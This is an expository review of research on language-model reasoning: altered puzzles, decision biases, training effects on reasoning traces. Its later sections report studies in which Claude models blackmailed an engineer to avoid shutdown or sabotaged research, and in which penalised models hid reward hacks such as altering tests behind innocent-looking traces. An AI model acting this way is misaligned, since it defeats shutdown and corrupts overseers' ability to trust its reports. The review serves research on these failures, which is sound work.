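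## Altered puzzles and decision biases: when reasoning leaves a habit in place

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed the conditions of 164 familiar problems so that the well-practised solution gives a wrong answer. They adapted 84 of these from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the MATH500 benchmark, and 80 from ten classic puzzles. Many of the changes make a problem trivial. In one well-known puzzle, the manager of a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can fit in another guest only by asking everyone to move. Jang and colleagues instead ask how an attendant can make space for a new car in an infinite garage that is only partly full, where the driver can simply park in an empty space.

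To solve a problem like this, a model only has to act on the condition in the prompt instead of the one that appeared many times in its training data. Because this takes no special ability, these problems are a good test of whether reasoning can override a trained disposition.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

In the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month, and so do their offspring once they mature. Jang and colleagues made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without a long reasoning trace gave that answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and worked out the usual Fibonacci growth. Another prompt included the statement that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of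 Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity. To measure it, they split each trace into paragraphs and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compared each paragraph with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

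C = (1/P) Σ 1[cos(rᵢ, r_orig) > cos(rᵢ, r_mod)]

P is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is one of them, and cos measures how similar two texts are. The bracket is 1 if the paragraph is closer to the original solution and 0 if it isn't. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, C is 60%.

Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell steeply above that. When reasoning models went wrong, their traces became more contaminated toward the end. The measure is rough, since a paragraph that mentions the old solution only to reject it may count as contaminated. The link with accuracy is unsurprising, because a trace that solves the wrong problem will usually have both a high ratio and a wrong answer. The rise within traces is more informative, because it suggests models often begin with the altered problem and drift back to the familiar one.

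The model changes the puzzle's conditions until its old skill fits them again, much as Don Quixote explains after his defeat that an enchanter has turned the giants into windmills. This looks like hysteresis, but it differs from the case of the farmers of Béarn, who could see that their world had changed and still could not adapt to it.

Suspecting a mistake in the question can be reasonable, because people make typing errors and few write out a puzzle about rabbits in which nothing happens. The suspicion is much harder to defend when the prompt expressly rules out the familiar problem.

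### Short working and long traces

Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family. On the 34 altered AIME problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59% and QwQ-32B scored 49%, but the error ranges overlap (51% to 67% and 42% to 56%). These scores also leave out runs in which the model's first 15 paragraphs did not reflect the changed condition. With all runs included, the scores are 46% and 42%, and QwQ-32B leads on the altered puzzles, 38% to 30%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes a model more rigid.

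Four other models can run with thinking switched on or off, which keeps the weights the same. These are their scores over all runs:

| Model | Altered AIME, thinking off | Altered AIME, thinking on | Altered puzzles, thinking off | Altered puzzles, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 30% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% | 21% | 65% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 46% | 66% | 66% |
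| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

Thinking helped none of the four models and made three of them much worse on the puzzles, though not simply because they overlooked the change. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's traces reflected the altered condition in 96% of puzzle runs, but only 37% of its answers were right.

However, Jang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step in both settings. A model with thinking off could still write some working, so its score doesn't measure how well it would have answered immediately. The comparison does show that a long trace can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it gets right with less working.

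Cutting the trace short produced a similar result. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%, so a developer could not fix the rigidity just by shortening the reasoning. More reasoning can also help. On the altered MATH500 problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 26.5% to 38.5% as its reasoning effort went from low to high.

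The mathematics scores are less reliable than the puzzle scores because some of the answer keys are wrong. The paper's appendix gives worked solutions to six altered mathematics problems, and three are faulty. One accepts x = −1, which makes a denominator zero. Another gives a minimum for a sum that can approach a limit but never reach it. The third gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction, although the conditions allow (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9), which is 1/84. A model that reasoned carefully would lose marks on all three. The puzzles have more obvious answers, so lower scores on them are better evidence of rigidity.

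On another set of altered puzzles, by contrast, reasoning models did better. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles and compared a reasoning model with a less deliberate one from each of three developers. OpenAI's o3 solved 60% and GPT-4o solved 30%. The scores were 58% and 48% for Google's models, and 54% and 46% for Anthropic's. But each pair consists of different models, so the reasoning model may be better for other reasons, such as being newer. Jang and colleagues' on-off comparisons are better evidence about the trace.

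Even the better models in *PHANTOM RECALL* sometimes changed the puzzle they were given. In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variation, all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The wording is odd enough that a person might read it the same way.

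Averages also hide changes in both directions. Google's reasoning model solved 33 puzzles that its counterpart missed, but missed 18 that its counterpart solved. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that turning on thinking in a single model corrected some wrong answers and made some right answers wrong, with more gains than losses. In some of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the trace reached the right conclusion but the model then gave a different answer.

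### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured how strong such a habit is before any long reasoning. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle. Nine models answered every item ten times, each time giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults each answered six items on paper.

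| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models and the people made opposite errors. About 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People more often took a real riddle too literally. The models also differed widely on the altered riddles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 86% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 35%.

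Models seem to fail altered riddles partly because they have memorized the originals. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

People may have done well on the altered riddles because they had no such habit to overcome. Fascendini and colleagues excluded participants' answers to riddles they already knew, whereas some of the models could recite them. A fairer comparison would test people who had told the cowboy riddle for years, some of whom might start explaining about the horse before they noticed the word "Monday".

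Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, so the results measure the models' trained dispositions, not whether a reasoning trace could correct them. But they explicitly turned thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. Google's Pro models normally think by default, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score may include some hidden reasoning. Jang and colleagues' puzzles are the closest test with thinking on, and their results give little reason to expect that thinking would raise the other models' scores.

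### Decision biases and longer reasoning

Psychologists often blame biases on quick, intuitive judgement and expect deliberation to correct them. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer reasoning reduces biases in language models, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan), availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias.

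Each vignette has a control version and a version that adds something which should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The model answers both on a scale of numbered options. Its bias score is

s = k (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T is the model's average answer to the manipulated version, μ_C is its average answer to the control, and n is the number of options. The sign k is +1 or −1, chosen so that s is positive when the answer moves in the direction of the human bias. If a high anchor moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 1.6/10, or 0.16, about the average Kraishan found for anchoring.

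He made 12,350 calls to seven models from four families, with reasoning limits of zero, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The reasoning model was not less biased than its counterpart in any family. The absolute bias score was on average 0.031 higher with reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. That difference could easily be chance, but the interval allows for a reduction of only about 0.01, which is small when most of the scores averaged between 0.24 and 0.30. No model's bias reliably fell as it wrote more reasoning.

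Only anchoring appeared in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. The framing effect was reversed, with an average score of −0.34. People tend to avoid risk when their options are described as gains and accept it when the same options are described as losses, but these models tended to do the opposite. Kraishan suggests that training for "rational" answers may have overcorrected the models. Longer reasoning did not bring the scores closer to zero.

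Kraishan also added one line to the anchoring prompts, telling the model to restate every number before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items and in five of the seven models. The average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). He contrasts this with the failure of longer reasoning, but with so few items the contrast is only suggestive.

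The models also reasoned much less than the higher limits allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437 tokens on average under the lowest limit above zero and 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, but averaged about 1,300 to 1,600 tokens under every limit. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effects of very long reasoning. Thinking could not be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with related models that have different weights. For Claude and GPT-5.1, he held the weights constant.

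Reasoning is also unlikely to help much here because the model sees only one version of the question, and an anchor's effect shows up only when someone compares answers to both. An estimate of 60% may look sensible even if the model would have said 45% without the anchor. No step in the trace can prove that estimate wrong, as a step could for the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. The null results therefore fit Leibo and colleagues' theory, which predicts that reasoning changes answers more readily where people can check them.

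Earlier results were a little more favourable to reasoning. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were less affected by framing than other models, but did no better on other biases.

### Impossible statistics

A bias may also survive reasoning when the model could have checked the answer. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers that a company keeps. One source, an analyst, described a sound method and sometimes added impossible statistics. In one case, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and reported a retention rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for a sample of that size is

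√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is more than 50 times too narrow.

When Pradhan and Goley showed models the claim alone and asked for a review, six models identified this flaw in at least 95% of cases. They did much worse at using that ability when they had to weigh the four sources. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with

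SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others. An index of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one run, the analyst put retention at 49% while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval seemed unrealistically precise and that "something seems off". It then decided to give the analysis significant weight and to estimate 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

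Across three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. However, the models gave little weight to an analyst whose technical jargon did not fit the task. OLMo 3, an open model, got better at spotting unsuitable methods over four stages of training. The gap in influence between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

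Doubts about the impossible figures seldom appeared in the traces. They were most common in the retention scenario, where they appeared in 12% to 29% of runs, depending on the model. Between about half and three-quarters of those traces still contained a later endorsement of the analyst. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 described an interval as "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the same analysis as the most methodologically rigorous. But when no endorsement followed, the doubt may have changed the estimate.

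Pradhan and Goley also switched thinking on and off in four models without changing their weights. In both settings, the models trusted impossible statistics almost as much as valid ones, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that reasoning does not correct the problem.

That conclusion may be too broad, because the comparison pools three scenarios that differ in difficulty. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely found the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so reasoning had little ability to draw on. In the retention scenario, they partly discounted the impossible figures. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the analyst 66% of the total influence when the analyst presented valid statistics and 44% when the statistics were impossible, the same as when the analyst described only a method. The pooled comparison can't show whether thinking caused this discounting.

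The study also contains some evidence that directed reasoning helps. In one condition, the prompt told models to check whether each source's precision fitted its sample size, whether any correlation was too high for the type of data, and whether the method suited the study. Pradhan and Goley say that this produced only blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures are more encouraging than that. Subtracting the index for impossible statistics from the index for valid ones shows how far each model told them apart:

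| Model | Gap without the checklist | Gap with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The gap between trust in good and bad statistics grew in all six models. Some models also lost trust in good statistics, which would be a problem in practice, and others came to trust both kinds more. Pradhan and Goley also stress that the checklist listed the flaws in advance. Still, most of the models distinguished good statistics from bad ones much better when the prompt included the questions to ask.

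### The car wash

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, February 2026) reported a clearer reversal. In the prompt, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive because the car must be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs with the bare question, and adding a description of its role to the prompt changed nothing.

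*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured this habit directly in seven models by forcing an immediate answer and comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Six models preferred walking however the researchers phrased the question, by average ratios ranging from about 9 to 1 to nearly a million to 1. The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible. Needing the car at the destination made driving more likely by roughly the same amount at every distance. The models thus treated a requirement as one more consideration, which a short distance could outweigh.

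*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because a number stated in the prompt outweighs an unstated requirement. In one example, a model recommended walking and then listed reasons, adding that the user might drive if they had trouble walking. Because the reasons came after the answer, they could not have produced it.

Jo then prompted the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, before answering, so it had to state the goal before reaching a conclusion. It now recommended driving in 85% of runs. Jo also tried providing facts about the car, including the car's model and where it was parked, without the writing framework. That raised the rate to only 30%, so relevant facts helped less than making the language model state its task.

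This is close to an override, but Jo changed the prompt as well as the reasoning, and the instruction to state a task may have been a hint. A cleaner test would keep the instruction and force an immediate answer, or paste the model's statement of the goal into a prompt without the framework. The result also comes from only one question, with 20 runs per condition.

A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the effect depends on the surrounding text. With the same framework alone, the model recommended driving in all 120 runs. Inside long prompts like those companies use in their products, that rate fell to 30% with one prompt and to zero with another. With the first prompt, seven of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

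### Noticing a fact and acting on it

Models often identify the fact that should change their answer. Qwen3-32B's traces reflected the altered conditions, and Claude Opus 4.5's output mentioned the impossible interval. Both models then treated the fact as something they could explain away or outweigh. Jo's framework probably works because, once the model has written that the goal is to wash the car, walking can't achieve it. In the source study, by contrast, a suspicious interval doesn't change the analyst's sound method or large sample, and the model still needs some basis for its estimate.

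*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on the kind of task. It compared thinking models with models trained only to follow instructions, and the thinking models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from a detected error two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension, the instruction-only models recovered more often and scored higher. The paper classes LogiQA2 as a pattern-matching task and concludes that thinking helps with computation but can hurt when recognising a pattern is enough.

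The altered puzzles fit only part of that account. They need almost no computation, and thinking often made the answers worse, as the paper would predict. But models get these puzzles wrong because they recognise the pattern. More likely, a trivial problem leaves little to work out in a long trace, and each extra paragraph gives the model another chance to return to the familiar puzzle. The same persistence usually leads to the answer on an ordinary AIME problem.

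In both the car wash and statistics checklist examples, a person also supplied the question the model needed. Reasoning models generate many questions on their own, but some of these help keep the habit in place. In the puzzle about infertile rabbits, for example, the model's reasoning included the question of what the puzzle's author could have meant, which is a sensible question about most badly worded problems.

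## How training shapes what a model writes as it reasons

A reasoning model that writes questions about what a puzzle's author could have meant must have learned to do so somewhere. Comparing its answers can't show where, so the origin test needs evidence about training. Some developers have published what they rewarded, and other researchers have varied the training to see how the reasoning changes.

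### Rewarding only the answer

The simplest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, a network trained only to predict text. It skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It then gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It rewarded correct answers and, separately, responses that put the reasoning and the answer between the required markers, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

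The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training method compared them with one another. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward. Roughly speaking, training makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that all 16 responses use the right format and four are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. If a correct response contains a mistake, the word "wait" and a correction, all of that text becomes more likely. Self-correction therefore spreads if responses that contain it turn out right more often than the rest.

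Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage its use of "wait" increased suddenly. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But the remark is weak evidence that the model had changed its approach, because in the part of the solution that DeepSeek prints, the model repeats the algebra of its first attempt after starting again.

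DeepSeek is also not quite right to attribute the longer responses solely to the model's own adaptation. After about 8,200 steps, the researchers doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The prompt also told the model to reason before answering, and the base model had presumably been trained on a lot of text in which people notice their own mistakes. DeepSeek didn't reward self-correction directly, but it created conditions in which this way of writing, which the model had probably already learned from people, would lead to higher rewards.

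The formula also helps explain why reasoning models write so much on easy questions. If all 16 responses are correct, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour one over another or penalise a trace that does nothing. Writing long traces helps the model earn rewards on hard problems, and the habit can then carry over to questions where it has no use, which is why Bourdieu would call it a transposable disposition.

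DeepSeek trained R1 differently because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It first trained R1 to imitate thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. It then rewarded R1 for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language, although this slightly lowered performance. In a later stage, DeepSeek scored both the trace and the answer for safety, but only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. Answer-checking therefore only partly explains R1's traces, and some of the dialogue that Kim and colleagues counted in them may be imitation. However, their own small model developed dialogue when they rewarded only its answers and format.

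### What the base model could already do

If training mostly strengthens ways of writing that a base model already has, a base model should be able to reason well with a little help. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and a reasoning model determined when to steer it.

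The researchers first collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces and used a sparse autoencoder to sort the activations behind them into a small number of categories, each corresponding to a step such as checking a result or revising an approach. For each category, they searched for a direction that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written at that point. During the test, the reasoning model processed the hybrid's text as it appeared, and the researchers used its activations to identify which kind of step should come next. They then added the matching direction to the base model's activations, leaving the base model's weights unchanged.

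The share of the gap recovered is

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is an accuracy. These are the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
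| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |

In the best case, the researchers steered only 12% of the tokens. They conclude that base models acquire most of their reasoning skills from ordinary text, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use those skills.

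The Llama result goes against that conclusion, at least for models that learned by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the steering directions may be less clean in small models. But size can't explain the difference between the models in the first two rows, which have the same base model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes writes already, whereas a model that imitates a larger one may pick up steps it would never have produced. That would explain the difference, though one pair of models is not enough to establish this explanation.

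The claim about timing is also weaker than the title implies. Besides the specific directions, the hybrid used one general direction that pushed its text towards the overall style of reasoning traces, such as writing in the first person. With that general direction alone, the first hybrid scored 76.8%, which accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. When the researchers applied the specific directions at random moments, the score was 77.8%, so choosing the right moments added only 6.6 points. That gain needs confirmation, because the same base model's scores in the first two rows differ by 4 points.

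The reasoning model also contributed more than the timing of the steering. At each steered token, the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. This selection may have passed some of the reasoning model's skill to the base model. The experiment is good evidence that a large base model can take many of the steps that reasoning requires, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

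*DeepSeek-R1* and the hybrid experiment together suggest that base models learn to correct themselves from human writing, and that training on checkable answers makes them do it more often. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering models that imitated R1 along a single direction can make them backtrack more often. Backtracking is therefore a disposition like any other, and a fairly easy one to adjust. It can still override a model's first answer, as the doctor's trained habit of questioning can override her first diagnosis.

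### Training models to recall rules

Developers can also decide what a trace should contain. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. This method trains a model to recall written safety rules in its trace and work out how they apply to the request.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model with the rules in its prompt writes traces that refer to them, and a judge model selects good examples. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to write the same traces, so it has to supply the rules from its weights. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the rules scores the model's answers. The judge doesn't see the traces, because rewarding a trace for looking good could teach the model to write traces that mislead.

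In Leibo and colleagues' theory, an explicit norm affects what someone does only when she recalls it. Deliberative alignment makes recall a trained disposition, so a request about explosives, for example, brings the relevant rule into the trace. That consideration clearly comes from the developer, who wrote the rule and trained the model to cite it.

The effect of a quoted rule on the model's decision is less certain. A model that quotes a rule against helping with explosives and then refuses might have refused anyway. In the models that Ri and colleagues studied, most decisions to refuse were settled early in the trace. Researchers could test whether a quoted rule matters by replacing it in the trace with a more permissive one and checking whether the model still refuses.

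Older tendencies may also remain after a model learns the new practice. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model they came from. Bourdieu likewise expected early dispositions to persist in people who had since learned new ways. If the paper is right, learning to recite a rule doesn't remove the tendency the rule is meant to restrain.

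### Reasons and demonstrations

Anthropic compared training on conduct with training on the reasons for it. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data. They then gave each copy opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged how often it did so:

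| Additional training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of refusals, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of those reasoned refusals | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison for the question of origin. Both sets of examples show the model behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. To produce the more effective set, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, much as deliberative alignment removes the rules. In the resulting examples, the model more often discussed why misconduct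 would be wrong, and training on them worked far better.

The advice data is more surprising because the model takes no action in those examples. A user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and the model helps them think it through. Training on these conversations changed how the model itself acted when it had email and other tools. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

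Kutasov and colleagues also ran broader automated audits, with situations unlike the dilemmas. Training on cases like the test had nearly eliminated misconduct in the test, but it didn't improve the audit results. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, also rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

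Training on reasons therefore produced a more transposable disposition, but this doesn't show that the model deliberates better. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model gives the user, and extended thinking was off in all of these datasets. The training may have made the model less inclined to blackmail, so that it would behave well even if it answered immediately. That would resemble Elder-Vass's account, in which deliberation affects conduct by changing dispositions beforehand, except that the model learned from deliberations written for it.

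What the models wrote in the tests did change. Before training, in a typical response that ended in blackmail, the model called the threat an "ethical gray area" and argued that being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its goal. In one response after training on advice, the model considered five options, including blackmail and alerting management, and decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. It also argued that a system willing to blackmail people ought to be shut down. Researchers could test whether these arguments cause the good conduct by pasting them into the original model's context, or by making the trained model act without writing any.

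Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction and other text. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats also helped, even though the model never needed those tools, which suggests that its good behavior had become tied to the setting in which it was trained.

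If fiction contributed to models' misconduct, better fiction might reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories in which AIs behave admirably, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. Some stories include a character's inner monologue as it handles self-criticism or sets boundaries. Adding about 12,000 such stories to other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the inner monologues were necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

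Of these experiments, this comes closest to training a model on what Archer calls internal conversation, although the conversation belongs to a fictional character. The models didn't fully adopt the character. After training on documents about the constitution, they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. This mismatch is some evidence that the models don't recognise the character's concerns as their own, which matters if a concern has to belong to someone who recognises it as hers.

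### Penalising what a model writes

In each of Anthropic's comparisons, the examples paired good reasons with good conduct. Training can also act directly on the written reasoning. Google has estimated how that affects reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that a broken program passes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run of this kind, which was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

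Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose in line with the features that indicate them, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A count of hacking terms in the traces would have made the training appear to be working very well.

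These figures are what one would expect from a penalty on words, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a program earns 1 point if it passes its tests, that honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and that mentioning a shortcut costs half a point:

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task | 0.4 | 0.4 |
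| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty for writing about shortcuts, training rewards open and silent shortcuts equally, and both more than honest work. With the penalty, silent shortcuts get the most reward, but open ones still get more than honest work, so the penalty discourages a model from writing about shortcuts but not from taking them.

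Google compared this run with a similar one that hid the reasoning from the training process. In that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. OpenAI had already found something similar in 2025. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", the models wrote innocent-looking traces and kept misbehaving.

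A reasoning trace that doesn't acknowledge a shortcut may still lead the model to take it. For example, a model might reason its way to altering a test by writing about making the output match what the test expects, without using any word that a grader associates with cheating. The Google figures can't show whether the traces affected the model's actions in this way, because they cover only what the model mentioned, not what it would have done if the trace had been different.

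A model's trace can stop matching its actions even when nobody penalises particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model learned to take shortcuts while its trace described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This happened when the training included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting far from its earlier outputs. The reason may be that a trace usually has many more tokens than the shortcut that follows, so the penalty stays small if the model changes its action but leaves its reasoning mostly as it was. DeepSeek also used a KL penalty for R1-Zero, but it was very weak, and DeepSeek updated the reference model for measuring drift every 400 steps.

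A follower of Bourdieu would say that the model in that experiment kept an old way of talking after its conduct had adapted to new conditions, roughly the reverse of what happened to the farmers of Béarn. A researcher who reads a sensible deliberation therefore cannot assume that the same training shaped both the deliberation and the action.

### Models trained to reason after the fact

Liu and colleagues deliberately produced post-hoc reasoning to test ways of detecting it. They chose three tasks on which a small model was right 15% to 18% of the time without a reasoning trace and at least 92% of the time with one. One task was to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, and another was to count the business days between two dates.

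They then trained copies of another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 examples per task. The ordinary copy learned from questions followed by correct reasoning and the answer. The post-hoc copy learned from the same reasoning and answers, but its prompts already contained the answer, so it learned to write out a full calculation that it didn't need to perform.

To detect the difference, Liu and colleagues compared the probability of the model's answer after its trace, p₁, with the probability of the same answer when they told it to write no reasoning, p₀. They call the result necessity:

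N = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

If p₁ is 90% and p₀ is 15%, N is about 0.89. If the two are equal, N is 0 and the trace is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues expected necessity to fall in the post-hoc copy as its training went on, and it did. But N can mislead when the model is nearly certain. With p₁ at 99% and p₀ at 90%, N is still 0.83, although the model would almost always give the same answer without the trace.

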